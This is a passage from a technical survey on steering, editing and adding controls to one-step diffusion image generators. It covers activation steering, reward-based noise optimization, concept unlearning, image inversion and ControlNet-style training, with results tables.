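This benchmark is weaker evidence about a single pass than the paper's title suggests. Surkov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on one-step runs but ran the benchmark on the four-step process, averaging each feature's activity over the steps. They also checked the examples by hand and kept those in which both images had come out as intended. The method needs a full run with the new prompt before it can transfer anything, so the benchmark tests whether the features carry the right content but not whether they can produce something that the prompt can't.

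### Whether one step shows enough

Tinaz and colleagues object that a single-step model cannot show how concepts develop over a run, which they consider essential for understanding and controlling diffusion. Surkov and colleagues give evidence that less is missing than one might expect. They applied their one-step autoencoders, without retraining, to SDXL Turbo in four steps and to ordinary SDXL in 20. The autoencoders reproduced a large share of the hidden states' variance throughout. The set of active features stabilized quickly and overlapped heavily from one step to the next for most of the run. Switching features on had visible effects in ordinary SDXL too. With classifier-free guidance, however, adding a feature to both the prompted and the unprompted evaluation made its effects inhibit each other. Adding it to one and subtracting it from the other worked best.

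That is good evidence that the same features keep their meaning across steps, but weaker evidence that little happens between steps, because neighbouring steps can be very similar while the first and last differ a lot. The features also changed most at the beginning, and other experiments found that much of the composition is still open then.

A sparse autoencoder can also reproduce much of the variance in hidden states while missing how they change. Yeung and colleagues trained an ordinary one on whole runs of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It reproduced 58 percent of the variance in the recorded hidden states but only 18 percent of the variance in what was new at each recording, and almost none of the latter near the end of a run. Their own version reproduced 31 percent of the variance in the new content and 47 percent overall, so it captured more of the changes but was less accurate on content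 carried over from earlier steps. An autoencoder trained on only one step has no chance to learn what is new in later steps.

The objection therefore holds for anyone who wants to learn about a 50-step sampler from a one-step model. It matters much less for controlling the one-step model itself, which has no later steps, so the development takes place across its blocks. Surkov and colleagues use a separate dictionary for each block, which makes it hard to follow one feature from block to block. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains a single dictionary across several U-Net blocks and the whole denoising run, so a similar dictionary could in principle be used to follow features through a one-step pass.

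### Graded control in a single evaluation

More recent experiments steer generators that really do run only once. Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransport*, used one-step versions of two text-to-image models, DMD2 and Nitro-1-PixArt. After each normalization layer that they target, they replace the activation a with

a′ = (1 − λ) a + λ (w ⊙ a + b)

Here ⊙ means multiplying number by number, w and b are lists of numbers that encode a concept such as "underwater" or "Ukiyo-e", and λ sets the strength from 0 to 1. Earlier methods fitted w and b separately for each concept, which took two to 21 minutes. Maiorca and colleagues trained a small network to predict them from a CLIP description of the concept in about a quarter of a second or less. On 158 concepts absent from its training, the network applied the concept about as well as LinEAS, the best-balanced of the earlier methods,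 but preserved the original prompt slightly less well.

The strength control works far better than asking for a strength in the prompt. On DMD2, the CLIP score for a style rose steadily from 0.196 at λ = 0 to 0.307 at λ = 1. Requesting a percentage in the prompt, as in "25% watercolour style", only raised the score from 0.281 at 0 percent to 0.294 at 100 percent, so the prompt mostly determines whether the style appears at all.

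Steered images were somewhat less faithful to the original prompt than images made by prompting. Human judges considered 44 percent of the steered DMD2 images faithful, compared with 58 percent of the prompted ones, and the gap was similar on Nitro-1-PixArt. When both images in a pair were faithful and the judge had a preference, the judge found that the steered image showed the concept better in 30 of 41 cases. That is a small sample, and judges chose "both" or "none" in more than half of all comparisons.

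Adding or rescaling by a fixed amount assumes that a concept changes in a straight line. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* with ordered series such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They generated all five versions from the same noise with FLUX-schnell in one step and recorded what one influential block added to the hidden state. The intermediate versions lay well off the line between the two ends. When they steered along that line, the hair stayed straight for a while and then suddenly curled.

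They therefore fitted a curve γ through the recorded states, along with a function e that estimates where on the curve an activation x lies. Moving it by an amount α gives

x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

If γ is a straight line, this reduces to adding a fixed vector. Butt and colleagues fitted the curves only on one-step runs and then used them unchanged in multi-step runs.

| Model | Steps | Movement towards the attribute: line | Curve | FID: line | Curve |
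|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-schnell | 1 | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX-schnell | 4 | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX Dev | 50 | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |

The movement score uses CLIP to compare the change in the image with the change in the wording, and higher is better. FID here measures the distance to images that the same model makes when the prompt asks for the attribute directly. One step scores at least as well as 50, apart from a slightly higher FID with the straight line. The comparison favours the one-step model because the curves come from that model. It still shows that this kind of control doesn't need a denoising trajectory, and that what researchers learn from a single pass can carry over to a related multi-step model.

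These methods work best on attributes such as style, age or weather, for which a developer can collect examples in advance. The method of Maiorca and colleagues applies the same change at every position, so it cannot make local edits. The painted features of Surkov and colleagues allow local edits, but a user has to find a suitable feature first. With a multi-step sampler, a user can mask part of x_t or compute a gradient for a new goal without preparing for it in advance.

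The curved steering has a simple form of feedback, since the correction depends on the current hidden state, but e(x) estimates only the position along one prepared concept. In principle, a program could decode a rough picture after some block, score it with any reward, and use the gradient to change the hidden state before the next block runs. This would be the closest equivalent of reward guidance within a single pass. It would have to work with distorted pictures like those Asiimwe and colleagues decoded from early blocks, and a change large enough to matter might produce a hidden state unlike any the later blocks received in training.

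## Steering and editing through the starting noise

Unlike the hidden states, the starting noise is an input, so anyone who runs a one-step generator can change it. Every edit made partway through a deterministic sampler's run corresponds to a change in the starting noise. A program can search for that change image by image, or a second network can learn to predict it. Editing an existing photograph usually requires first finding the noise that would reproduce it.

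### Sending the reward back to the noise

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, search for better noise with the gradient of a reward. ReNO stands for reward-based noise optimization, and it works as follows:

1. Draw starting noise ε and generate an image from it in one evaluation.
2. Score the image with one or more rewards.
3. Compute how the score depends on each number in the noise. This gradient runs back through the reward networks, the decoder and the generator.
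4. Shift the noise slightly in the direction that raises the score, generate a new image and go back to step 2.

After 50 rounds, the program returns the best-scoring image it has made. The generator's weights never change. Apart from momentum, which smooths the updates, each round computes

ε ← ε + η ∇_ε [K(ε) + Σ λ_i R_i(G(ε, c), c)]

Here c is the prompt, η is a step size and λ_i is the weight of reward i. Eyring and colleagues use four rewards. Three of them, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, are networks that predict which images people will prefer, and the fourth is the CLIP score.

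The term K keeps the noise statistically ordinary. An array of d independent Gaussian numbers almost always has a length ‖ε‖ close to √d, so the search favours noise of a likely length:

K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

K is highest at a length of √(d − 1). For SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, d is 16,384 and the usual length is about 128. Because K depends only on length, it is also near its maximum for an array of ones, which looks nothing like noise. The search stays away from such inputs mostly because it is short and the program caps the size of each gradient. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 rounds of the same search on SD-Turbo moved the noise about 29 units from where it began, roughly a sixth of the distance between two independent noises.

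The lack of a trajectory helps this kind of search. With a 50-step sampler, the gradient must pass through every step and can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Eyring and colleagues compared ReNO with DOODL, an earlier method that optimizes the noise of a 50-step model. With the CLIP score as the only reward, DOODL took 20 minutes per image and raised the score by 0.03. ReNO took 10 seconds on SD-Turbo, the one-step student of the same model family, and raised it by 0.12.

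Real generators are smooth enough for this search to have a usable gradient, although the exact one-step map of the two-point data set would provide none. The table shows scores on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether the image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Generator | Score before | Score after | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
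| PixArt-α DMD | 0.45 | 0.59 | 25 |
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.62 | 20 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.54 | 0.65 | 30 |
| HyperSDXL | 0.56 | 0.65 | 50 |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.64 | 0.72 | 30 |

FLUX Dev, which takes many more steps than FLUX-schnell, scores 0.68. For the FLUX-schnell images, the researchers took a shortcut by optimizing the noise with one-step generation and then running the model in four steps from the result. The noise optimized for one step evidently also worked well for four.

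The generators improved much more at counting, and at giving each of two objects its own colour, than at relative positions. Even after the search, the five generators placed objects correctly in only 12 to 21 percent of cases. Eyring and colleagues suspect this is because the reward networks are themselves poor at judging how objects relate to each other. Very different generators had similar scores, which fits that explanation.

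### Higher scores and worse pictures

A search that follows a reward can find images that score higher than their quality warrants. When Eyring and colleagues optimized an aesthetic score, the score went up, but the images did not always look better. They suggest that the small network that predicts the score is easy to exploit because its input is only the image, not the prompt.

Optimizing a single reward also had side effects. On SD-Turbo, optimizing only the CLIP score raised the benchmark score for giving objects the requested colour from 0.55 to 0.66, but lowered the aesthetic score from 5.65 to 5.48. With all four rewards together, the colour score rose to 0.78 and the aesthetic score to 5.70. A combination is harder to exploit because an image has to exploit flaws in several reward networks at once. When the researchers left one reward out of the search and measured it afterwards,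 it had still improved in 74 to 98 percent of images, depending on the reward and the generator. This is weaker evidence of real improvement than it seems, because several of the networks were trained on similar data and may make the same errors.

Human judgements are a better check. In paired comparisons, people preferred SD-Turbo with ReNO to plain SD-Turbo 77 percent of the time, and to 50-step SDXL more than 60 percent of the time. The gain was larger for appearance than for faithfulness to the prompt. So the higher scores mostly corresponded to better pictures, at least with four rewards and a short search.

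The frozen generator also limits the damage, because it still makes something like an image as long as the noise stays close to ordinary noise. In one demonstration, the reward measured only the amount of one colour. The search recoloured a car and then began to change the background, but it did not produce a solid block of colour, which would have scored highest.

The search restored some of the variety that distillation removes. Eyring and colleagues generated images from 50 different noises for each of 110 prompts and used an image-recognition network to measure their average similarity. The search lowered it from 0.77 to 0.71 for SD-Turbo, compared with 0.62 for the 50-step model. They think optimization makes the samples more distinct by adding structure to the noise, but they did not test this.

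### Learning the correction in advance

ReNO optimizes the noise from scratch for every image. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) introduces LeNO, which trains a network to correct the noise directly. LeNO also works with rewards that have no gradient, such as the output of an outside program.

The network μ takes the starting noise and the prompt and outputs a change. LeNO adds some fresh noise δ to this change, applies it, and restores the original length:

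a = η μ(ε, c) + σ δ

ε′ = ‖ε‖ (ε + a) / ‖ε + a‖

The frozen generator then makes its image from ε′. The image experiments use η = 0.3 and σ = 0.2. The network μ is a copy of the generator with small trainable additions to its weights, so making an image takes two evaluations, one for the correction and one for the image itself.

To train μ, the program draws 32 versions of a from the same starting noise, generates all 32 images and scores them. Each version gets an advantage, which says how far its reward R_i lies above or below the group's average R̄, in units of the group's standard deviation s:

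A_i = (R_i − R̄) / s

Training then makes the changes with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. This is a form of group relative policy optimization, which developers also use to train language models.

Random trials can find a direction even where the gradient is zero. In the two-point data set, with noise of 0.37 and a reward for −1, about 3 percent of trials cross zero when σ = 0.2, so a group of 32 has a 65 percent chance of containing at least one success. With σ = 0.1, the group's chance falls to about 0.3 percent. Kim and colleagues saw something similar with SDXL-Turbo. Learning was slow when σ was 0.1 or less, was fastest near 0.2, and collapsed above about 1.2, when the random part swamped the learned one.

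The fresh noise also lets them limit how unusual the corrected noise becomes. If μ were always zero, LeNO would only turn the noise in a random direction and keep its length. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so the population of noises would stay exactly the same. From this, Kim and colleagues prove that

KL(corrected noise ‖ ordinary noise) ≤ (η² / 2σ²) E‖μ(ε, c)‖²

Penalizing the size of μ during training therefore holds down the divergence. Unlike K in ReNO, this penalty covers every property of the noise, not just its length. But the bound is loose for large arrays. If each of the 16,384 numbers in μ had a size of 0.1, the bound would be about 184, and even a divergence of 1 is easy to notice. The penalty seems more useful as a way to restrain training than as a guarantee. With ImageReward as the goal, the gain was 0.19 without the penalty, 0.25 with a small weight and only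 0.01 with a weight a hundred times larger.

Kim and colleagues trained a separate correction for each of three rewards on SDXL-Turbo:

| Method | Evaluations per image | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 5.34 | 21.93 | 0.76 |
| Earlier learned correction that needs reward gradients | 2 | 5.38 | 21.95 | 0.94 |
| LeNO | 2 | 5.46 | 22.72 | 1.02 |
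| Best of 800 random noises | 800 | 5.71 | 22.99 | 1.20 |
| ZeNO, a search without gradients | 800 | 5.75 | 23.04 | 1.26 |
| LeNO, then the best of 50 | 100 | 5.95 | 23.19 | 1.44 |

One correction gives about a third of the gain from 800 random tries on the aesthetic score, and about three quarters on PickScore. The earlier learned method may do badly here partly because of its settings. On SANA-Sprint, where both methods trained on ReNO's four rewards, the earlier method scored 0.71 on GenEval and LeNO scored 0.70, compared with 0.67 without a correction. LeNO increased SANA-Sprint's time per image from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

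The correction has to depend on the particular starting noise, because an average correction helps very few noises. When Kim and colleagues did not give μ the starting noise as input, so that it could learn only one change per prompt, the reward rose a little and then stalled.

Kim and colleagues found no sign of images that score well but look worse. Variety stayed within a few percent of the original, two automatic measures of image quality improved, and training on one reward also raised the other two. But the evidence is thinner than for ReNO, because they ran the variety and quality checks on models with 800 training steps, while their settings list 5,000 for the full training, and no people judged the images.

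LeNO also bears on the protein result that seemed to show a clear loss of control. In *SPID*, rescaling the starting noise left almost none of a one-step generator's protein backbones designable. LeNO instead keeps the length of the noise and changes its direction. On two other one-step backbone generators, it raised the designable share from 15 to 31 percent and from 29 to 42 percent. ZeNO, with 480 trials for every backbone, reached 28 and 40 percent. These generators were much better to begin with than the one in *SPID*, so the figures can't be compared directly. They do show that the failure of rescaling is weak evidence about what other changes to the noise can achieve. LeNO made the proteins slightly more alike, and its training took about 36,000 reward calculations, as many as ZeNO uses for 75 backbones.

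### Noise that exposes incomplete unlearning

Developers sometimes use further training, called concept unlearning, to stop a generator from producing certain content, such as nudity or an artist's style. A one-step generator produces no half-finished image for a filter to check, so a filter can catch what the training fails to remove only in the prompt or the finished image.

After unlearning, a model given the same prompt may omit the removed content for most starting noises but still generate it for others. Ordinary unlearning draws its training noise at random, so it may rarely train on the noises where the content survives. Komaei Koma and colleagues instead use a ReNO-style search during training to find such noises for the current model, apply the usual unlearning update to them, and repeat. The unlearning loss stays the same, so the procedure can be added to existing methods.

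They tested it with five methods on SD-Turbo, using 200 prompts for explicit content and 20 noises per prompt. The table shows how many of the 4,000 images a classifier still flagged. The classifier flagged 2,052 of the unmodified model's images.

| Unlearning method | Random training noise | Searched training noise |
|---|---|---|
| AGE | 374 | 308 |
| EAP | 297 | 168 |
| ESD | 800 | 343 |
| ACE | 559 | 206 |
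| RECELER | 675 | 65 |

The searched versions used fewer training updates than the standard ones. When the researchers cut the standard methods to the same number of updates, all five produced many more explicit images than the searched versions, so the choice of noise seems to explain the difference. Five annotators checked a further 2,000 images per model and found less nudity with searched noise in every case. Nudity appeared in 7 to 19 percent of images from models trained with random noise and 1 to 10 percent from those trained with searched noise.

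A test with only one noise per prompt would have missed much of this. On that test, AGE and EAP even looked slightly worse with searched noise, each by two images out of 200, a difference that could easily be chance.

Results for artistic styles and objects were less impressive. Across ten styles, all five methods suppressed the target style better on average, but two of them also damaged the other styles more. RECELER suppressed styles most strongly, but a classifier recognized the remaining nine only 55 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the unmodified model. Most of that damage came from RECELER itself, because the recognition rate was already down to 59 percent with random noise. For objects, the paper reports an average relative improvement of 15 percent, but the standard methods already left the object recognizable in at most 0.4 percent of images, so there was almost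 no room for improvement.

Komaei Koma and colleagues don't claim complete removal, and some starting noises still bring back removed content. People who use a service that accepts only prompts can't choose the noise, but they can still get one of these noises by chance, so the failure rate over many noises is the more relevant figure.

### Why inversion needs small steps

To edit a photograph, a program must first find the particular noise from which the generator reproduces it, a step called inversion. It can then generate again from that noise with a changed prompt, and much of the original should remain.

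With an ordinary diffusion model, the sampler can follow its equation in the other direction, from the image at t = 0 to noise at t = 1. Undoing an Euler step from time t to a less noisy time r exactly would require the velocity at x_t, which is the state the program is trying to find. The program uses the velocity at x_r instead:

x_t ≈ x_r + (t − r) v(x_r, r)

If the step is small, the two velocities are almost equal and the backward path stays close to the forward path. The approximation fails in a single large step. At t = 0 the input is the clean image and contains no trace of any noise, so the best guess for the noise is its average, which is 0. The velocity is then −x_0, and a full step gives x_0 − x_0 = 0. Every photograph therefore maps to the same array of zeros, just as one plain step from any noise ends at the average of the data.

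The error shrinks as the number of steps increases. Suppose each "image" is one number drawn from the same bell curve as the noise. (The two-point data set doesn't work here because all positive noise ends at +1, so the starting noise can't be recovered from the result.) The exact flow takes an image of 0.80 back to noise of 0.80. One step gives 0, four equal steps give 0.58, and fifty give 0.78.

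A one-step generator lacks even this approximate route because it has only learned to map noise to images. One could run a search like ReNO's with similarity to the photograph as the reward, but that again takes many evaluations per image. A network trained to map images back to noise is faster.

### Invertible consistency distillation

Starodubcev, Khoroshikh and colleagues (2024), in *Invertible Consistency Distillation for Text-Guided Image Editing in Around 7 Steps*, train two consistency models from the same teacher. One jumps towards the image, as usual. The other jumps towards the noise, and its training needs only a different boundary condition. Instead of f(x, 0) = x, it must satisfy

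f(x, 1) = x

so that pure noise, not a clean image, comes back unchanged.

Making a single jump from photograph to noise and another back was too inaccurate. The usual multistep procedure for consistency models can't help, because it adds fresh noise that would replace details of the photograph with new ones. Starodubcev and colleagues therefore divide the time from 0 to 1 into three or four segments and train each model to jump deterministically to the end of the current segment. An edit takes three or four evaluations to reach the noise and as many to return, so this is a few-step method with intermediate states.

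Two additional losses make the models undo each other. If f_image and f_noise are the jumps in the two directions, the first loss is

L = E[d(f_noise(f_image(x_s)), x_s)]

where x_s is a noisy image at the boundary of a segment and d measures the difference. This loss trains only f_noise. The second swaps the order of the jumps and trains only f_image.

The method inverts without guidance, because inverting with strong guidance gives noise that is unlike ordinary noise. This causes another problem if the program then generates with guidance, because the run leaves the path that inversion followed. Most of the harm comes from guidance at high noise levels, so the researchers switch it on only later in the run. They measured the effect by inverting and reconstructing 5,000 photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure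 of pixel error. Higher is better, and 3 more points means half the squared error.

| Model | Steps each way | No guidance | Guidance throughout | Guidance only below t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50 | 22.98 | 14.12 | 19.58 |
| Distilled pair | 4 | 19.19 | 13.87 | 16.72 |
| Distilled pair with both extra losses | 4 | 22.27 | – | 19.66 |

With the extra losses, the student model reconstructs a photograph in eight steps nearly as well as the teacher does in a hundred. Delaying the guidance mainly preserves the objects in the scene, while the extra losses preserve fine detail.

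Starodubcev and colleagues compared an SDXL version of their editing method with ReNoise, which refines its inversion by repeated evaluation. Judges saw the original and both results, and weighed how strong the edit was against how well it preserved the source. On replacement edits to 140 COCO images, they chose the eight-step method 64 percent of the time over ReNoise with SDXL-Turbo, which needs 44 steps. On PieBench, a benchmark with many types of edit, they chose it 63 percent of the time. With the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method beat several slower ones on the COCO images but fewer on PieBench. The researchers suspect that harder edits need more steps.

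### SwiftEdit

In *SwiftEdit*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) use one network evaluation to map an image to noise and one to map noise to an image. Their generator G is SwiftBrush v2, a one-step text-to-image model. They train a second network F, which starts as a copy of G, to predict the noise for a given image.

Training has two stages. In the first, G makes the training images, so the correct noise for each is known. If ε is that noise, z the resulting latent image, and ε̂ and ẑ the predicted noise and the reconstruction, the loss is

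L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + ‖ε − ε̂‖²

In the second stage, F learns from 5,000 real photographs, whose correct starting noise is unknown. The loss compares each photograph with its reconstruction, using a network that measures differences in structure and texture. When trained with this loss alone, F tends to embed a faint copy of the photograph in the noise. That improves reconstruction but makes the image hard to edit, because the generator reproduces the copy regardless of the new prompt.

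To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues use a multi-step diffusion model during training. The predicted noise, ε̂, is mixed into the photograph at some intermediate time t, and the diffusion model estimates the noise in the mixture. If ε̂ resembles ordinary noise, the estimate matches it. If it doesn't, the difference gives a direction for correcting F. The editor doesn't use these intermediate times when it runs.

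In SwiftEdit, extra attention layers in the generator G also receive features of the source image, so the noise doesn't have to encode the whole photograph. SwiftEdit therefore controls the image only partly through noise. Without these layers, the PSNR of reconstructed photographs fell from 24.35 to 18.57.

To confine the edit to one area, the program runs F with both the old prompt and the new one. The two predicted noises differ most where the change in wording matters most, so the program turns this difference into a mask. The new prompt has more influence inside the mask, and the source image has more influence outside it. A user can also draw the mask or adjust the strength of the edit. Masks drawn by hand for the benchmark gave only slightly better results than the automatic ones.

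Nguyen and colleagues tested SwiftEdit on the 700 images of PieBench. They calculated PSNR only over the area that should stay the same, and used CLIP scores to measure the match to the new prompt.

| Method | Steps each way | PSNR of the background | CLIP, whole image | CLIP, edited area | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-text inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt | 50 | 27.03 | 24.75 | 21.86 | 134 |
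| Plain inversion with Plug-and-Play | 50 | 22.28 | 25.41 | 22.55 | 12.6 |
| Invertible consistency distillation | 4 | 26.93 | 22.42 | 19.07 | 1.62 |
| TurboEdit | 4 | 22.43 | 25.49 | 21.82 | 1.32 |
| SwiftEdit | 1 | 23.33 | 25.16 | 21.25 | 0.23 |

(The paper also gives squared pixel errors, on which SwiftEdit beats null-text inversion. For the fast methods, however, those errors are too small to be consistent with the PSNR values, so the table leaves them out.)

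TurboEdit works with few-step models such as SDXL-Turbo. It shifts the noise schedule so that the inverted noise at each step has the same statistics as the noise these models normally use. It follows the new prompt slightly better than SwiftEdit but preserves the background slightly less well.

Invertible consistency distillation preserves the background best of the fast methods but has by far the lowest CLIP scores, which suggests that it often left the image nearly unchanged. The original paper reports stronger edits. The method has settings that trade preservation against change, and the two evaluations may have used different ones. Because a method can always improve one of these measures by worsening the other, neither is very informative alone.

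In a study where 140 people compared SwiftEdit, TurboEdit and null-text inversion on 20 edits, 48 percent preferred SwiftEdit for following the instruction and 40 percent preferred it for preserving the background. Twenty edits is a small sample, but one evaluation in each direction was enough for SwiftEdit to compete with methods that took between five and 600 times as long.

The experiments also show that the predicted noise has to stay close to Gaussian. When Nguyen and colleagues removed both losses that enforce this, the CLIP score for the whole image dropped from 25.16 to 22.91.

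### Editing without inversion

Some methods avoid searching for a matching noise. InfEdit, for example, edits with a consistency-distilled model and replaces actual inversion with what Starodubcev and colleagues call "virtual" inversion. In their tests, people preferred invertible consistency distillation to InfEdit on both sets of images, so skipping inversion had not yet produced better edits.

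The simplest version of the idea for a one-step generator would be to draw any noise, generate one image with the old prompt and one with the new prompt, and add the difference to the photograph:

x_edited = x + G(ε, new prompt) − G(ε, old prompt)

The generated scene won't match the photograph. If the cat is on the left in the photograph but on the right in the generated image, the difference will edit the right side of the photograph, where there is no cat. A model that accepts intermediate times can make the comparison on a partly noised copy of the photograph, which still contains the layout. A generator that accepts only pure noise can't use such a copy, and choosing noise that gives the right layout is the same problem as inversion.

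A generator with its own encoder can map a photograph directly to a latent point, so an edit can change that point. In sphere encoders, a design from 2026, an encoder learns to spread images evenly over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, and a decoder learns to turn points on it back into images. The decoder makes a new image from a random point, and the encoder finds a photograph's point in one pass. How faithful an edit is depends on how well the encoder and decoder reconstruct the photograph, and an editor still has to find the direction on the sphere that makes the desired change.

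## Training new controls into a one-step generator

Users cannot draw a sketch in Gaussian noise, so the starting noise is poorly suited to requests such as making an image follow given outlines. A developer can instead train the generator to accept the outlines as an extra input. Training can also build in a general preference, such as one for images that people tend to like. Both controls are in place before generation begins, so neither requires correcting a half-finished image.

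### ControlNet and its loss

For multi-step models, the best-known method of this kind is ControlNet, which *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced. Its extra input is a control image with the layout of the desired picture, such as an edge map, a human pose or a depth map, which records how far away each point is. *Layout-to-Image Generation with Localized Descriptions using ControlNet with Cross-Attention Control* (2024) explains the mechanics. ControlNet copies the first half and the middle of the generator's U-Net, gives the copy the control image, and adds the copy's features to those of the original. In the notation of *OmniControlNet* (2024), slightly adapted:

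h′ = h + Z_2(E_copy(x_t + Z_1(c), t))

Here c is the encoded control image, E_copy is the trainable copy, and h is the hidden state of the frozen original at the same place. Z_1 and Z_2 are layers whose weights all start at zero, so the copy changes nothing at first and training begins from a working generator.

Training uses the ordinary denoising loss. The training program extracts a photograph's edges with an edge detector, adds noise to the photograph, and trains the copy so that the whole network predicts the noise better. The best prediction is an average over all the photographs that fit both the noisy state and the edges, which is exactly what a sampler that takes small steps needs.

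A one-step generator has to turn the same prediction into a finished picture. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Consistency Training*, consider training it with

L = E‖G_φ(ε, c) − x_0‖²

where φ stands for the added weights. As in one plain step from pure noise, the best output is an average, here E[x_0 | c] over all images that fit the condition. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black (−1) or white (+1), and the condition fixes the first. If the condition is white, the best output is (1, 0) for every starting noise. The first pixel is right and the second is grey. The control works, but everything it leaves open is blurry.

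### Controls for consistency models

The first attempts to avoid this blur used consistency models. In its simplest experiment, *CCM* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) attached a ControlNet trained for a diffusion model, unchanged, to a consistency model. The images followed the general layout but often looked unrealistic. When filling in a masked area, the model also changed the picture outside the mask.

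Xiao and colleagues then kept the consistency model frozen and trained a new ControlNet with the consistency loss, which compares the outputs for two neighbouring noise levels of the same image. The new images looked more realistic, but the only evidence is example pictures, all made with four evaluations of the model. Training took about 160 days on one A100 chip for each kind of condition, as much as training the underlying consistency model. An alternative that required less computing was to train one small adapter shared by several diffusion ControlNets. The adapter also improved images for two kinds of condition absent from its training.

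This recipe needs a network that accepts partly noised images, so it doesn't work for a generator that accepts only pure noise.

### Matching image and condition together

Joint distribution matching extends DMD from populations of images to populations of image-condition pairs. *Adding Additional Control to One-Step Diffusion with Joint Distribution Matching* (2025) shows that the divergence between the pairs has an upper bound with two parts:

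KL(p_t^G(x_t, c) ‖ p_t(x_t, c)) ≤ KL(p_t^G(x_t) ‖ p_t(x_t)) + E[−log p(c | x_t)]

The first part measures realism and is the usual DMD loss. The second is small when the condition is easy to recognize in the generated image. Because the two are separate, the teacher doesn't have to accept the condition, and another model can supply p(c | x_t).

The bound omits a term for how uncertain the condition remains given the generated image. Minimizing the bound therefore favours images that show the condition as clearly as possible, even if real images often show it less clearly.

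### Noise Consistency Training

Luo and colleagues wanted to add a control to a finished one-step generator without distilling it again. One shortcut is to draw noise, let the frozen generator make an image, extract the condition from that image, and train the adapted generator to return the same image. The target is now a single sharp picture instead of an average. But the noise alone determines that picture, so the network can learn to reproduce it without using the condition. In use, the noise and the condition are unrelated, whereas this training only pairs noise with a condition extracted from the image it produces.

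Noise Consistency Training moves gradually from related pairs to unrelated ones. It mixes fresh noise ε′ into the original noise:

ε_σ = √(1 − σ²) ε + σ ε′

At σ = 0 the noise belongs to the condition, and at σ = 1 it has nothing to do with it. The square root keeps the variance at 1, so taken by itself every ε_σ is ordinary Gaussian noise, which the generator can turn into an image. Each round of training works as follows:

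1. Draw ε, make an image x = G(ε) with the frozen generator, and extract the condition c from it.
2. Draw ε′ and mix it in at two neighbouring levels, σ and a slightly higher σ⁺.
3. Compute the noise consistency loss, L_con = d(G_φ(ε_σ⁺, c), sg[G_φ(ε_σ, c)]), where d measures the difference between images and sg marks a fixed target.
4. Compute the boundary loss, L_bound = d(G_φ(ε, c), x).
5. Update the added weights φ to lower L_con + λ L_bound.

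In the two-pixel example, the condition is "first pixel white", and the noise (0.37, −0.5) gives a white pixel and a black one. Mixing in fresh noise sometimes turns the first number negative, and the original generator would then make the first pixel black. The consistency loss instead pulls the output towards the output for the noise just before that bit of mixing, where the first pixel was still white. The network gradually learns to make the first pixel white from any noise.

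As in consistency models, the consistency loss alone would accept a generator that always produces the same grey square. But here the clean end of the process is noise that the network still has to turn into a picture, so developers can't build the boundary condition into the network, and the boundary loss takes its place. The weight λ is meant to rise while the boundary loss exceeds a set margin and fall once it is below. (The paper's update rule contains the consistency loss at this point, probably a misprint.)

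Luo and colleagues prove that the method produces the right images if the boundary loss is zero and the outputs have the same distribution at every mixing level. The distribution is then right at σ = 0 and, because it doesn't change between levels, also at σ = 1.

The actual training loss is stricter because it compares individual outputs. In the two-pixel example, a correct generator sets the second pixel by the sign of the second noise number. Fresh noise sometimes flips that sign, which leaves the distribution unchanged, but the loss still penalizes the flip. Training may therefore make the generator respond less to its noise, and the main comparison does not measure variety separately.

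That comparison covers four conditions: sharp edges from the Canny edge detector, softer outlines from a neural network called HED, depth maps, and small images to enlarge eightfold. The first number in each cell is FID. The second is the average difference between the requested condition and the one a program extracts from the generated image. Lower is better for both.

| Condition | ControlNet on the diffusion model | Same ControlNet on a one-step generator | Joint distribution matching | Noise Consistency Training |
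|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations per image | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canny edges | 14.48 / 0.113 | 22.74 / 0.141 | 14.35 / 0.122 | 13.67 / 0.110 |
| HED outlines | 19.21 / 0.101 | 28.04 / 0.113 | 16.75 / 0.055 | 14.96 / 0.060 |
| Depth | 15.25 / 0.093 | 22.49 / 0.097 | 16.71 / 0.093 | 16.45 / 0.088 |
| Enlargement | 11.93 / 0.065 | 15.57 / 0.126 | 13.23 / 0.068 | 12.17 / 0.053 |
| Average | 15.22 / 0.093 | 22.21 / 0.119 | 15.26 / 0.085 | 14.31 / 0.078 |

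Noise Consistency Training has the best averages, but the 50-step ControlNet has a better FID for depth and enlargement, and joint distribution matching follows HED outlines more closely. FID here compares the outputs with images the base diffusion model makes without any control, so it measures how much the control changes the model's usual output, not how close the images are to photographs. For spatial conditions like these, a single pass loses little or nothing compared with 50 steps.

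Attaching the existing ControlNet without retraining did much worse, which agrees with what Xiao and colleagues saw in consistency models. Noise Consistency Training's lead over joint distribution matching is small, and those figures come from the researchers' own reimplementation. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't need another round of distillation.

Both losses were necessary. For Canny edges, removing the boundary loss raised the FID from 13.67 to 216.93. Without the consistency loss, the generator's images did not follow the edges, and the difference from the requested condition rose from 0.110 to 0.165.

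The method also works when the condition is a reference picture instead of a layout. With one network evaluation, it produced images that matched the reference picture and its caption about as well as those that IP-Adapter, a standard method for this task, produced with 100 evaluations.

### Distilling a teacher that already has the control

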